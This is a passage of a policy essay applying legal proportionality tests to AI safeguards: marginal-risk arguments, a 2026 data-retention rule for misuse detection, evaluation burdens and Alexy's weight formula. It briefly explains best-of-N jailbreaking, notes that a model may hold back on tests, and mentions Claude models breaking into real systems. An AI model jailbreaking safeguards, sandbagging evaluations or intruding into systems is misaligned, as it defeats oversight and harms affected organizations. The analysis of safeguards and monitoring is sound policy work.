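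Nobody doubted that hindering Iran's nuclear program was a legitimate aim. Two lower courts upheld the order, but the UK Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four. According to the court's summary, the majority saw two problems. First, the trial judge had found that the risk came from banking in general, and that Bank Mellat's access to British markets was no more dangerous than that of comparable banks. Second, the Treasury's justification in court differed from the one ministers had given Parliament. Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles* describes how the Treasury stopped presenting the bank as an active participant in financing the program and began presenting it as an unwitting one. That change undermined the order, because any bank can be an unwitting participant.

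Lord Sumption, who wrote the lead judgment, stopped short of finding that the order had no rational connection to its aim, since it may have done some good. But he found that the Treasury had no adequate reason for burdening this bank and not the others, and that the harm to the bank was out of proportion to whatever the order could achieve. The four dissenters thought the Treasury had good reasons for not involving every Iranian bank and deserved a wide margin of judgment. By a separate vote of six to three, the court also held that the Treasury should have given the bank notice and a chance to respond.

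Unlike an order aimed at one company, a capability threshold that applies to every developer largely avoids this problem, because it treats equally capable models alike. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A British judge reviewing that order would have asked what danger those models posed that rival models did not. The government could have answered well by showing that they were clearly more capable, but that answer would hold only until another developer matched them.

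### If rivals carry on

*Bank Mellat* concerned a burden that a government put on one business. When Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, it made a related argument about burdens on itself, that restraint by one developer may not make the world safer if its rivals continue.

Anthropic's Risk Reports must now acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution to the total is small. If Anthropic concludes that systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and wants to go ahead partly because others would pose that risk anyway, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits it expects from continuing and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

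Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors, must both explicitly approve the report. This is a real check because it takes the decision away from the two people closest to it. But Anthropic itself decides whether industry-wide risk is high and whether marginal risk played a major role, and if it answers no to either question, neither body has to approve the report.

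A deeper problem is that Anthropic's definition of marginal-risk analysis takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which are unavoidable only for a company acting alone. If five developers have similar models, each can truthfully report that its own withdrawal would change little, and all five can continue while together they create the whole danger. Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem, and concedes that the situation it fears most, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

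### "Our share is too small to matter"

Governments have made the same argument about climate change, and courts have rejected it. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), several states sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency replied that such rules would not meaningfully reduce the states' injuries, because growing emissions from countries such as China and India would probably offset any reduction.

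The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that American transport produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and that regulators do not usually solve a huge problem all at once. A domestic cut would slow the growth of global emissions "no matter what happens elsewhere". Chief Justice Roberts objected in dissent that new cars accounted for only a fraction of those emissions, and that nobody could predict what would happen to the 80% of greenhouse gases that came from abroad. The dispute was about standing, meaning whether the states had enough at stake for a court to hear them. So the majority needed to find only that regulation would reduce the risk to some extent, which is close to the suitability standard.

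The Dutch Supreme Court went further in *Urgenda* (2019). It upheld an order requiring the state to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, even though the Netherlands produced around half a percent of the world's emissions. The court relied on the state's duty to protect life and private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It held that each country must do its part, since otherwise every country could excuse itself by pointing to the others, and that "no reduction is negligible", because each one leaves more of the remaining carbon budget.

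The Dutch government had also warned that polluting businesses would move abroad. The appeal court in The Hague rejected this argument in 2018 because the government had not shown that they would. Developers who argue that their restraint is futile could face the same demand for evidence.

### Where the analogy breaks

The climate rulings rest on the physical fact that each tonne of carbon dioxide not emitted leaves less in the atmosphere, unless someone else emits it instead. AI risks only sometimes add up in this way.

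Loss of control is the closest match. Suppose five developers each run systems with an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The combined chance is about 4.9%. If one developer eliminates its own risk, the total falls to about 3.9%, so it removes nearly its whole share, whatever the others do.

Misuse is different, because an attacker needs only one model. If five equally capable models are available and one developer adds strong safeguards, the attacker can switch to another, and the danger may hardly change until all five have them. This looks more like *Bank Mellat* than *Urgenda*, since a buyer of nuclear parts who can't use one bank can try the next. The appeal court in The Hague accepted a similar argument in 2024, when it overturned an order requiring the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45%. The court reasoned that, for the fuel it sells, Shell could comply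 by no longer reselling other producers' oil and gas, and another trader would take over the business. The environmental group Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

Restraint can also backfire if it lets a less careful company take the lead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can cut its own risk from 2% to 1% by slowing down, while the rival that might overtake it runs a risk of 5%. If only the leader's risk matters, slowing down still helps as long as the chance of losing the lead is below one in four. A developer that cites competitors as a reason not to slow down therefore has to show how likely it is to fall behind and how much worse the rival would be, as well as that others will continue.

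However, some evidence suggests that restraint spreads. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and the White House accord later encouraged similar steps across the industry. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at comparable cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

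Amodei is not a neutral source, and the accord might have included evaluators anyway. Still, if other companies copy a safeguard, it contributes more than its direct effect on one company's models, and a suitability analysis should count that. Amodei thinks the example works better when it comes from the leading company, but he acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field, and the analysis should count that drawback too.

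## Necessity: whether a milder measure would protect as well

A safeguard that does some good can still fail the proportionality test if a milder one would protect people equally well. To check this, a judge lists the measures that could have served the aim, discards those that would protect people less than the measure under review, and picks the least burdensome of the rest. The government's measure fails the test if it is more burdensome than that one.

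Suppose a developer wants to stop people from using its model to break into computer networks, and has three options (the figures are invented). Turning off all security help would stop 90% of attempted misuse, but every programmer would lose a useful tool. Screening requests one at a time would stop 60% and bother almost nobody. Reserving security help for verified professionals would also stop 90%, and would shut out mainly students and hobbyists. Screening is the mildest option, but it is ruled out because it protects less. Verification protects as well as turning off all security help and burdens fewer people, so turning it all off is unnecessary.

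Now suppose verification would stop only 88%. A strict reading rules it out too, and the harshest option passes because it stops two percentage points more. Real alternatives almost never match exactly, so most cases depend on how strictly the judge reads "equally effective". The Prussian landowner's lamp, for example, could have gone out in a storm. Lord Reed's version of the question allows a looser reading, because it rules out only alternatives that would "unacceptably" compromise the objective. The looser reading avoids absurd results, but it brings some balancing into the necessity step, since the loss of protection a judge will accept depends on how much the alternative reduces the burden.

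Uncertainty about effectiveness usually favors the stricter measure. The effect of turning a feature off is fairly predictable, while the effect of verification depends on how many attackers can fake a credential. If turning the feature off is 90% effective and estimates for verification run from 70% to 95%, nobody can show that verification protects as well. In Canada the government must justify the limit, which should help the milder measure, but it may rely on reason and logic where evidence is impossible to get, and it can reasonably argue that an untried alternative might fail. When the risk is a remote catastrophe, there are no past disasters against which to compare safeguards, and a difference too small to measure could still matter. Unless someone produces evidence about the alternatives, the necessity step will rule out few strict safeguards.

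### How much testing may a regulator demand?

Mougan and colleagues have applied the test to AI most directly so far, in an article published in *Science* in February 2026 after a series of workshops at the European AI Office. The article is about a duty to evaluate models and does not settle when a regulator may restrict their training or release. "Effectiveness" therefore means how much an evaluation reveals about a risk, though the evaluation protects people only if someone acts on the result.

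The article gives four criteria for judging whether an evaluation reveals enough to be suitable:

- Realistic: the test resembles real conditions, with noisy inputs, incomplete information and human factors.
- Sensitive: the score moves when the model's ability changes. A test that every model passes, or every model fails, reveals little.
- Specific: the test measures abilities that matter for the risk in question, such as a step in a cyberattack.
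- Rigorous: the test is valid and reliable by the standards of measurement science.

Each is a matter of degree, so regulators, with advice from scientists, would have to decide case by case how much is enough.

The burden of an evaluation consists of its intrusiveness and the computing power, time and staff needed to build and run it. An evaluation is intrusive if, for example, evaluators need access to sensitive parts of the model or have to interrupt its use.

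The article graphs the burden and effectiveness of evaluation methods. Each curve represents one method, and each point on a curve is a version of that method, for example with more samples or better tools. The frontier consists of the versions that pass the necessity step, because no other version reveals at least as much information with less burden. The table below illustrates the graph with invented numbers. Information is scored from 0 to 100, with a required minimum of 40, and burden is the provider's cost in thousands of euros.

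| Evaluation (all numbers invented) | Information | Burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test, 50 tasks | 30 | 5 | Unsuitable: below the minimum |
| Screening test, 500 tasks | 45 | 10 | On the frontier |
| Realistic test, 10 tasks | 42 | 25 | Unnecessary: the 500-task screening test reveals more for less |
| Realistic test, 40 tasks | 70 | 40 | On the frontier |
| Large-scale test, 200 tasks | 73 | 95 | On the frontier, just |
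| Large-scale test, 1,000 tasks | 90 | 150 | On the frontier |

Four of the six evaluations survive, so necessity tells the regulator what it may not demand without telling it what to choose.

The 200-task version remains an option only because it scores three points more than the 40-task realistic test, and it costs more than twice as much. Mougan and colleagues would let a regulator treat two evaluations as equally effective if the difference between them is negligible for the risk at hand. If three points are negligible, the regulator can rule out the 200-task version, which saves the provider €55,000. If each score could be off by five points, a three-point gap doesn't establish which test reveals more. A single score is also a simplification, because one evaluation may be more informative than another about some aspects of a risk and less so about others. Where the evidence remains ambiguous,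 Mougan and colleagues accept that someone has to make a value judgment.

### Three tests for hacking ability

The article works through one scenario, in which a malicious person uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three existing methods.

HonestCyberEval gives the model the pieces of code that contain planted flaws. This makes the job much easier than a real attacker's, so success is only a weak sign of danger, but a model that fails even with this help probably couldn't carry out a real attack. The test is also cheap to set up and run. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, so its scores are less likely to bunch at the top or near zero, but evaluators have to set up and coordinate several systems. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws, which makes its results statistically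 stronger, but it appears to be the most expensive.

Mougan and colleagues conclude that each of the three methods has versions that neither of the others can match at a lower burden. Necessity therefore eliminates none of them, and the regulator has to choose by balancing. The conclusion is plausible, but they argue it from descriptions of the tests, without figures for what each one costs or reveals, so a provider who wanted to contest an order to run CyberGym would have no figures to dispute.

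The article proposes that a regulator start with a cheap test and stop if the model clearly fails it. If the result is inconclusive or the model does well, the regulator moves to a more demanding test, and continues until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. The article reconciles proportionality with the precautionary principle by giving that confidence considerable weight in the balancing.

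With the invented costs above, suppose the regulator uses the 500-task screening test, the 40-task realistic test and the full large-scale test in turn. If 70% of models fail the first and need no further testing, and half of the rest can stop after the second, the average cost in thousands of euros is 10 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.15 × 150 = 44.5, compared with 150 for giving every model only the full test. But a model that needs all three tests costs €200,000, which is €50,000 more than starting with the full test. OpenAI's Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, so giving it a screening test would waste time. The article allows for this by letting a regulator decide where to start based on early signs of risk, such as how a developer trained a model or how widely it will release it.

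Stopping tests early is safe only if the model can't do the task. A low score can also mean that testers gave the model poor tools or that the model held back. OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, and a regulator that allowed an early test to end the inquiry wrongly would be approving the same mistake.

Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to work out how much an evaluation must reveal to be suitable, how to tell which evaluations are equally effective, and how to make them cheaper or less intrusive without losing information. They ask people who build evaluations to publish the burden and effectiveness of their tests alongside those of rival tests. The lack of a way to establish equal effectiveness seems the most serious gap, because the necessity step consists almost entirely of establishing it.

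A safeguard's effect is even harder to measure than a model's skill at finding flaws. Evaluators can plant flaws and count how many the model finds, but they can't count the attacks the safeguard deterred.

### Thirty days of customers' conversations

In a 2026 dispute over misuse detection, a milder measure emerged after a developer had called the strict one essential. Many banks, hospitals and law firms want zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI company discards their prompts and the model's answers after processing each request. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required customers to give up this arrangement and let it keep their conversations for 30 days if they wanted to use its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.

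According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company retained requests because some attacks become visible only across many of them. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker submits variations of the same prompt, often hundreds of times, until one succeeds. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, 300 attempts will succeed at least once about 95% of the time, and a system that keeps no record of requests can't detect the pattern. Anthropic also limited the intrusion. By default, no employee could read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access.

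The burden was still heavy enough that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests because it would have had to expose its private questions. In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might cost it business, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

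Days later OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across a customer's requests, while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls or is encrypted with keys OpenAI's staff don't have. OpenAI learns what type of activity triggered an alert, but its staff can't read the conversation.

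In September Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, under their own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyber or biological weapons and stolen credentials, and send any alert to the customer. The public beta opened on November 23, as Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, reported. Each alert produces what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, a file that contains no prompts or responses, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. (It is unrelated to the safety cases, or safety arguments, that OpenAI requires before a release.)

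### Whether the protection stayed equal

Anthropic says a milder measure did protect as well. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes the company's promise of a system that offers "complete privacy" while "still being state-of-the-art at preventing adversarial use". Whether the milder measure protects as well probably depends on who the attacker is.

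The new design may work better than the old one when a thief has stolen a customer's credentials, because the customer wants to catch the thief and its security team can check with the employee whose account was used. The same may be true when an AI agent exceeds its instructions inside the customer's network.

If the attacker is the customer itself or a corrupt member of its security team, the alert goes to the wrong people. An Anthropic reviewer could open the flagged conversation under the old rule, but now the customer's team reviews the transcripts and reports back, so Anthropic depends on an honest report. This danger is reduced because a large bank is unlikely to build a biological weapon and Anthropic limits the beta to eligible organizations. But the protection then depends on vetting customers as well as monitoring them, and it would weaken if Anthropic relaxed the vetting to win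 business.

A careless customer is a more ordinary problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. The customer also pays for the storage. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said that OpenAI's version, in his view, likewise moves the work of investigation to the customer without removing it. Customers evidently prefer this burden to the old one.

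An attacker could also spread the work over accounts at several companies. Anthropic justified retention partly by the need to compare activity across accounts, but did not say in its announcement whether the new system can do this when each company holds its own data.

The months in between are harder to reconcile with the word "essential". Until the new system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. For those customers it went back to screening requests one at a time, which it had said could not catch the most sophisticated misuse. Perhaps it judged these customers safe enough to exempt, in which case a milder measure, an exemption for vetted customers, may have been available in June. Otherwise Anthropic accepted less protection for a few months to keep their business. Either decision could be sensible, but they affect differently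 whether the June rule was necessary, and outsiders can't tell which one Anthropic made.

### Who could check

A customer sees the alerts it receives, but not the attacks the system missed or what happens at other companies. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards, but its staff can't read the conversations. Anthropic knows most about how the detection works, but it wants to sell the product and can miss failures in its own safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company disclosed that a gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

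*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that when Anthropic and OpenAI first described their new systems, neither had published an independent audit or the criteria its software uses to classify something as an attack. Gogia thinks such systems are entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying them.

The privacy that makes the new design milder also makes it harder to check. In a dispute over three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems, the Office of Rep. Casar objected in a letter that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its claims about its safeguards while it withheld the logs. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic would not have the customers' logs, so an investigator would have to ask each customer separately.

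*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, discusses confidential computing, which processes data in protected hardware, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider confirm what software is running there. A company could use these to show that its monitor is the one it promised and that employees can't read the data the monitor processes, but not that the monitor catches attacks.

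To compare how well the old and new systems protect, independent testers could send simulated attacks through both and count how many each catches. Small differences take many attacks to detect. If the old system catches 95% and the new one 93%, testers need about 2,200 simulated attacks on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of statistical significance. With 100 on each, they would most likely find no significant difference, which would not mean the systems are equal.

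Organizations that could run such a test already exist. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company began letting METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire assess its safeguards and monitoring from the inside in November. Without results from such a test, a judge would have to decide whether a plausible design counts as an equally effective one. The new system is probably the better choice because the old rule burdened customers so much, but that argument belongs to the balancing stage rather than to necessity.

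### What necessity would ask of a tier

The retention rule also suggests that for tiered safeguards to pass the necessity step, their developer would first have to record the alternatives it rejected. In June, Anthropic's record might have covered per-request screening, storage under the customer's control, an exemption for vetted customers and a shorter retention period. For each alternative, the company would give the expected loss of protection, the burden saved and the evidence that would change its mind. If customer-controlled storage was not ready in June, recording that would have been a good defense of the rule and would have committed Anthropic to switching once it was ready.

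Recording the rejected alternatives when the decision is made matters because people find reasons afterwards, as the Treasury did in *Bank Mellat*. EU judges also expect some assessment in advance, and annulled restrictions on the pesticide fipronil because officials had not assessed their impact. Anthropic publishes an archive of its former safety goals, with their original wording and what became of them. The archive helps readers check whether the company did what it planned, but it doesn't list the milder safeguards that the company considered and rejected.

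A record written by the developer alone will probably omit some milder measures. Anthropic designed the new system with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest US banks, who could refuse to buy it. Researchers wrongly blocked by a biological-weapons classifier are scattered and have little bargaining power. In court, the person under the restriction can propose a milder measure. A company that wants to imitate the test needs some way for such users to do the same.

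Necessity also requires narrow targeting, because a rule that covers people who pose no danger usually has a milder version that leaves them out. The June rule was narrow in one respect, since it left zero data retention in place for less capable models. But the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which run from December 2025 to August 2026, involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, none of which the June rule covered. These cases suggest that capability alone may be a poor guide to where monitoring is most useful, though they don't make the rule a mistake, because Fable 5 was new and a more capable model could do more damage in the same hands. The retention period also needs a reason. If nearly every attack that Anthropic detects shows up within ten days, the benefit of keeping data for the other twenty has to outweigh the burden.

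Finally, a safeguard should end when the reason for it no longer holds. Under the June rule, Anthropic deletes most data after 30 days, but it set no date for reconsidering the rule itself. The reason could lapse because a milder method comes to protect as well, or because unmonitored models become just as capable, so that monitoring one company's customers no longer prevents much harm. A year without incidents is weaker evidence that the safeguard is no longer needed, since the safeguard may have prevented them.

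Legislatures sometimes make a law expire unless they renew it, so that it doesn't outlast the need for it. That suits a measure that burdens users for little proven gain, but it's risky for one that protects third parties, because a developer could drop the protection by doing nothing. A fixed review date seems better for such safeguards. The measure would stay in force until the developer shows someone outside the company that the danger has passed or that a milder measure now works as well.

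## Balancing: weighing an improbable catastrophe against certain costs

A safeguard can serve its aim and have no milder equivalent, yet still impose a burden greater than its benefit. In the last step of the proportionality test, a judge weighs the two. In most cases the judge can picture both. When a safeguard is meant to prevent an improbable catastrophe, the burden is visible today, for example when a model refuses to answer biologists' questions, but the benefit is an unknown reduction in the chance of something that has never happened.

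The best-known attempt to structure this comparison comes from Robert Alexy, a legal philosopher at the University of Kiel. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had objected that courts have no rational standards for weighing one right against another, so they weigh them arbitrarily or out of habit. Alexy (2003) answered with a formula in *On Balancing and Subsumption*.

### The weight formula

The formula builds on a rule that Alexy calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. The judge grades each side as light, moderate or serious. When Germany's Constitutional Court reviewed health warnings on tobacco, it considered them a light interference with producers' freedom to do business. The health risks of smoking are serious, so the court called the result obvious.

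A harder case involved *Titanic*, a satirical magazine that described a paraplegic reserve officer as a "born Murderer" and later as a "cripple". A lower court awarded him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression, which only an equally serious injury could justify. "Born Murderer" was one of a series of joke labels the magazine gave various people, and the court thought it injured the officer moderately at most. "Cripple" humiliated him for his disability, which was a serious injury. The court therefore allowed damages only for the second insult.

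To grade the side that a measure protects, the judge asks how badly that side would suffer if the state did nothing. Alexy then adds two more factors. Abstract weight is the importance a right has before anyone looks at the facts of the case. The right to life, for instance, outranks the general freedom to do as one likes. Reliability is how well the evidence supports the claims about what the measure will do. The full formula is:

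> Weight of the restricted right = (intensity of the burden × its abstract weight × its reliability) ÷ (harm of not acting × its abstract weight × its reliability)

If the result is above 1, the restricted right takes precedence and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure stands. If it is exactly 1, balancing does not settle the matter and the legislature may choose.

Intensity and abstract weight each score 1, 2 or 4. Reliability scores 1 if the premises are certain or reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible, and 1/4 if they are merely "not evidently false". Alexy thinks the numbers illustrate a structure, and that judges still have to argue for every grade rather than measure it.

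### Scoring a speculative catastrophe

Suppose a regulator allows only vetted laboratories to get advanced biology help from a model, because someone might otherwise use it to start a devastating pandemic. Assume that both sides have the same abstract weight, so it cancels out. The burden on researchers who lose access is moderate (2) and certain (1), so their side scores 2 × 1 = 2. The pandemic would be harm of the highest seriousness (4), but the evidence that this model would make one possible is speculative (1/4), so that side scores 4 × 1/4 = 1. Dividing the first score by the second gives 2, so the safeguard fails.

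Better evidence would change the outcome. The table shows the heaviest burden that the worst possible catastrophe can justify, assuming the burden is certain and the legislature may choose either way when the two sides weigh the same.

| Evidence for the catastrophe | Score of the catastrophe | Heaviest certain burden it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 4 × 1 = 4 | Serious (4) |
| Plausible | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | Moderate (2) |
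| Not evidently false | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | Light (1) |

The pattern resembles the Pharmacy judgment, in which harsher restrictions needed stronger proof. It also fits a decision Alexy analyzes, in which Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis because the legislature's factual assumptions, though uncertain, were at least "maintainable". Alexy scores that level of certainty as 1/2. He infers that the ban was at most a moderate interference with liberty, since a serious one (4) would have outweighed even the gravest danger to health after discounting for uncertainty (4 × 1/2 = 2). A reader who thinks criminal punishment is a serious interference could equally infer that either the court's decision or the formula is wrong.

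The burden can be uncertain too, and a regulator who discounts speculative dangers has to discount speculative benefits in the same way. The researchers certainly lose access, but it may be only plausible that they would otherwise have found a cure. If the burden's moderate grade depends on that cure, its weight falls to 2 × 1/2 = 1 and the case becomes a tie.

### What expected value adds

Economists would usually compare the two sides by expected value, multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. (The American judge Learned Hand applied similar reasoning to negligence.) A 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion deaths amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. If the vetting rule cuts that risk by a tenth, it prevents 10,000 expected deaths. Suppose the rule also delays medical research enough to cause 500 deaths. It then prevents 20 times as many expected deaths as it causes,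 yet it fails by two to one on Alexy's scale.

The two methods disagree because Alexy's scale has a narrow range. With equal abstract weights, the lowest score a side can get is 1 × 1/4 = 1/4 and the highest is 4 × 1 = 4, so the two sides' scores can differ by at most a factor of 16. A disaster that kills a thousand people and one that kills a billion both count as serious and both score 4, although the second is a million times larger. This does little harm in disputes over insults or shop licences, but in a dispute over an improbable catastrophe it discards the main argument for the safeguard, which is the size of the harm.

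Expected value accounts for the size of the catastrophe but depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the true chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected toll falls to 100 deaths, and the rule prevents ten of them, far fewer than the 500 lives lost to delayed research. Past events can't show which probability is right. Someone who can't defend a higher probability can also exaggerate the size of the disaster instead, so a regulator who relied on expected value alone could justify almost any restriction.

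### Reliability is not probability

Alexy's 1/4 rates the reliability of a premise, not the probability of an event. Alexy (2014) explains in *Principios formales* that reliability concerns what people know about things, not the things themselves. If good data show that an aircraft meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, the probability of such a failure is tiny and the premise about it is highly reliable. For an AI-assisted pandemic, the probability might be tiny or substantial, and the premises are unreliable either way.

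The formula has no separate variable for probability, so a judge has to account for it in another score. Suppose one danger has a well-measured 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and another has a chance anywhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in a million. If the judge scores only the quality of the evidence, the well-measured danger gets 4 × 1 = 4, as though the disaster were certain. If the judge also lowers the reliability score for improbability, both dangers may get 1 overall, and the result no longer distinguishes a known small risk from an unknown one.

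Alexy's later refinement can give remote catastrophes even less weight. He splits reliability into an empirical and a normative part and multiplies them, so the lowest value becomes 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The normative part covers disputed value judgments, such as whether the loss of future generations through human extinction counts in addition to the deaths of people alive today. If the case for a safeguard had the lowest reliability on both parts, even the worst catastrophe would score 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, less than a light burden. Alexy finds it intuitive that such weak premises take away almost all the weight of the strongest reasons for interfering with a right. This is reasonable protection against governments that invent emergencies, but it would also defeat the case for a safeguard against a real danger that scientists didn't yet understand.

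### Possible repairs

One repair is a finer scale, and Alexy allows nine grades, from "very trivial" to "very serious", which double from 1 to 256. The catastrophe in the vetting example then scores 256 × 1/4 = 64, while a burden in the middle of the moderate range scores 16, so the safeguard passes by four to one. But only the number of grades has changed, not the facts. Alexy says the reliability scale could be refined too. Extending it in the same way, down to 1/256, would reduce the catastrophe's score to 1, and the safeguard would fail by sixteen to one. The formula gives no reason to prefer one scale over another, except that judges must be able to understand the grades. Alexy doubts that anyone could make sense of a category like "seriously slightly moderate".

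Another repair is to drop the assumption of equal abstract weights. If life scores 4 and freedom of research scores 1, the catastrophe reaches 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4 on the original scale and outweighs the researchers' 2. García-Yzaguirre's *Abstract Weight Revisited* defends abstract weight as a priority between principles that holds however severe the interference is, though other reasons can override it. But because the priority doesn't depend on severity, it gives the same boost to a rule that might save one life as to a rule that might save a billion. The two weights also cancel out again if the restriction causes deaths by delaying medicine.

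A more promising repair is to treat exposure to the danger as the harm, grade its intensity by probability and severity together, and use reliability only to grade the quality of the evidence. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion deaths would still be serious, while the same chance of a broken leg would be light. The regulator would state a range for the probability and the number of deaths, and rate the evidence separately. The vetting rule still fails on the simple scale, where a serious harm with speculative premises scores 1. But the regulator can see how to strengthen its case, either by finding evidence that makes the danger plausible or by lightening the burden through a narrower or shorter-lived rule.

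### Whether inaction also needs certain premises

Under Alexy's second law of balancing, a heavier interference with a constitutional right requires more certain premises. This requirement protects people from a state that cites dangers it can't demonstrate. A ban on training large models would therefore need better evidence than a duty to test them.

It is less clear whether the law also applies when the state does too little. Alexy treats the harm of not acting as a hypothetical interference with the right that the state leaves unprotected. If more serious interferences of this kind also require more certain premises, a state needs very good grounds for thinking a possibly catastrophic model is safe before leaving it unregulated. His formula doesn't require such grounds. It gives each side's claims of harm less weight when the evidence for them is poor, so ignorance about a model reduces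 the weight of the catastrophe and favors leaving the model unregulated. If the state needed good evidence of safety, the same ignorance would favor regulation.

A practical reason to apply the law only to restrictions is that people can imagine endless disasters, and a state that had to disprove each one before leaving anyone alone could restrict nearly everything. The drawback is that evidence about an irreversible harm may not appear until the harm has happened. Courts already tolerate some of this asymmetry, because they review claims that the state did too little to protect people less strictly than claims that it restricted them too much.

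The asymmetry is harder to defend for a developer, because the developer creates the danger by releasing a model. If exposing outsiders to that danger is the interference that needs justifying, then under Alexy's law, the worse the possible harm, the more certain the developer must be of the premises on which it calls the model safe. To get this result, the claim that needs good evidence has to change from "this model is dangerous" to "this model is safe enough". Swapping the two sides of the formula isn't enough, because a speculative catastrophe would still score 1 against benefits of 2, and the release would go ahead.

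Developers sometimes have thin evidence for that claim. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its models posed very little risk of automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had become too capable for most of the company's tests of autonomous ability. A survey of 16 informed people can make a premise plausible, but it is probably not enough to make it reliable.

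### Looking at severity first

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity but doesn't specify how to combine them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) compare several ways to do so in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. One is to multiply probability by severity to get expected risk, but they think this can overlook an extreme harm by counting it as minimal risk if it is improbable enough.

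They argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach, in which a regulator first asks how bad the harm could be and estimates its probability only if the harm is bad enough. Suppose one system could kill thousands of people but probably never will, while another makes small mistakes every day. A regulator that looks at severity first will investigate the potentially lethal system, while one that screens for probability first may drop it before considering how many people it could kill.

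As evidence, Gasiola and colleagues point to the Act's bans and its list of high-risk uses. With some exceptions, the Act bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, regardless of how probable the harm is. Probability comes in later for systems on the high-risk list, because a provider can avoid the stricter duties by showing that its system poses no significant risk. The Act also distinguishes uses by purpose, banning emotion recognition at work but allowing it for medical or safety reasons.

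The biometric ban is weak support for taking improbable harms seriously. A camera that identifies everyone in a public square is certain to interfere with their privacy, so the legislature could justify the ban without relying on an improbable harm. A regulator can use severity-first classification to decide which dangers to study, but must still decide how heavy a burden an improbable danger can justify. Gasiola and colleagues accept this, and combine severity-first classification with a balancing of the system's benefits, the reduction in risk and the cost of regulation.

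Their warning about "risk hacking" is more directly useful for tiered safeguards. A company that assesses its own risk can choose the definition of probability that gives the lowest answer. Suppose a conversation with a model has a 1 in a billion chance of leading to a serious harm. The risk is negligible for one conversation, but if people have a billion such conversations a year, the chance of at least one serious harm that year is about 63%.

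A company could also equate an event's probability with its past frequency, which would give an unprecedented catastrophe a probability of zero. This even gives the company a reason to collect less data. A more cautious statistician would ask which probabilities the record rules out. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten years without a catastrophe are compatible with an annual chance as high as 26%. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make it easier to spot when a company has chosen the one that suits it.

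### Reducing risk "as far as possible"

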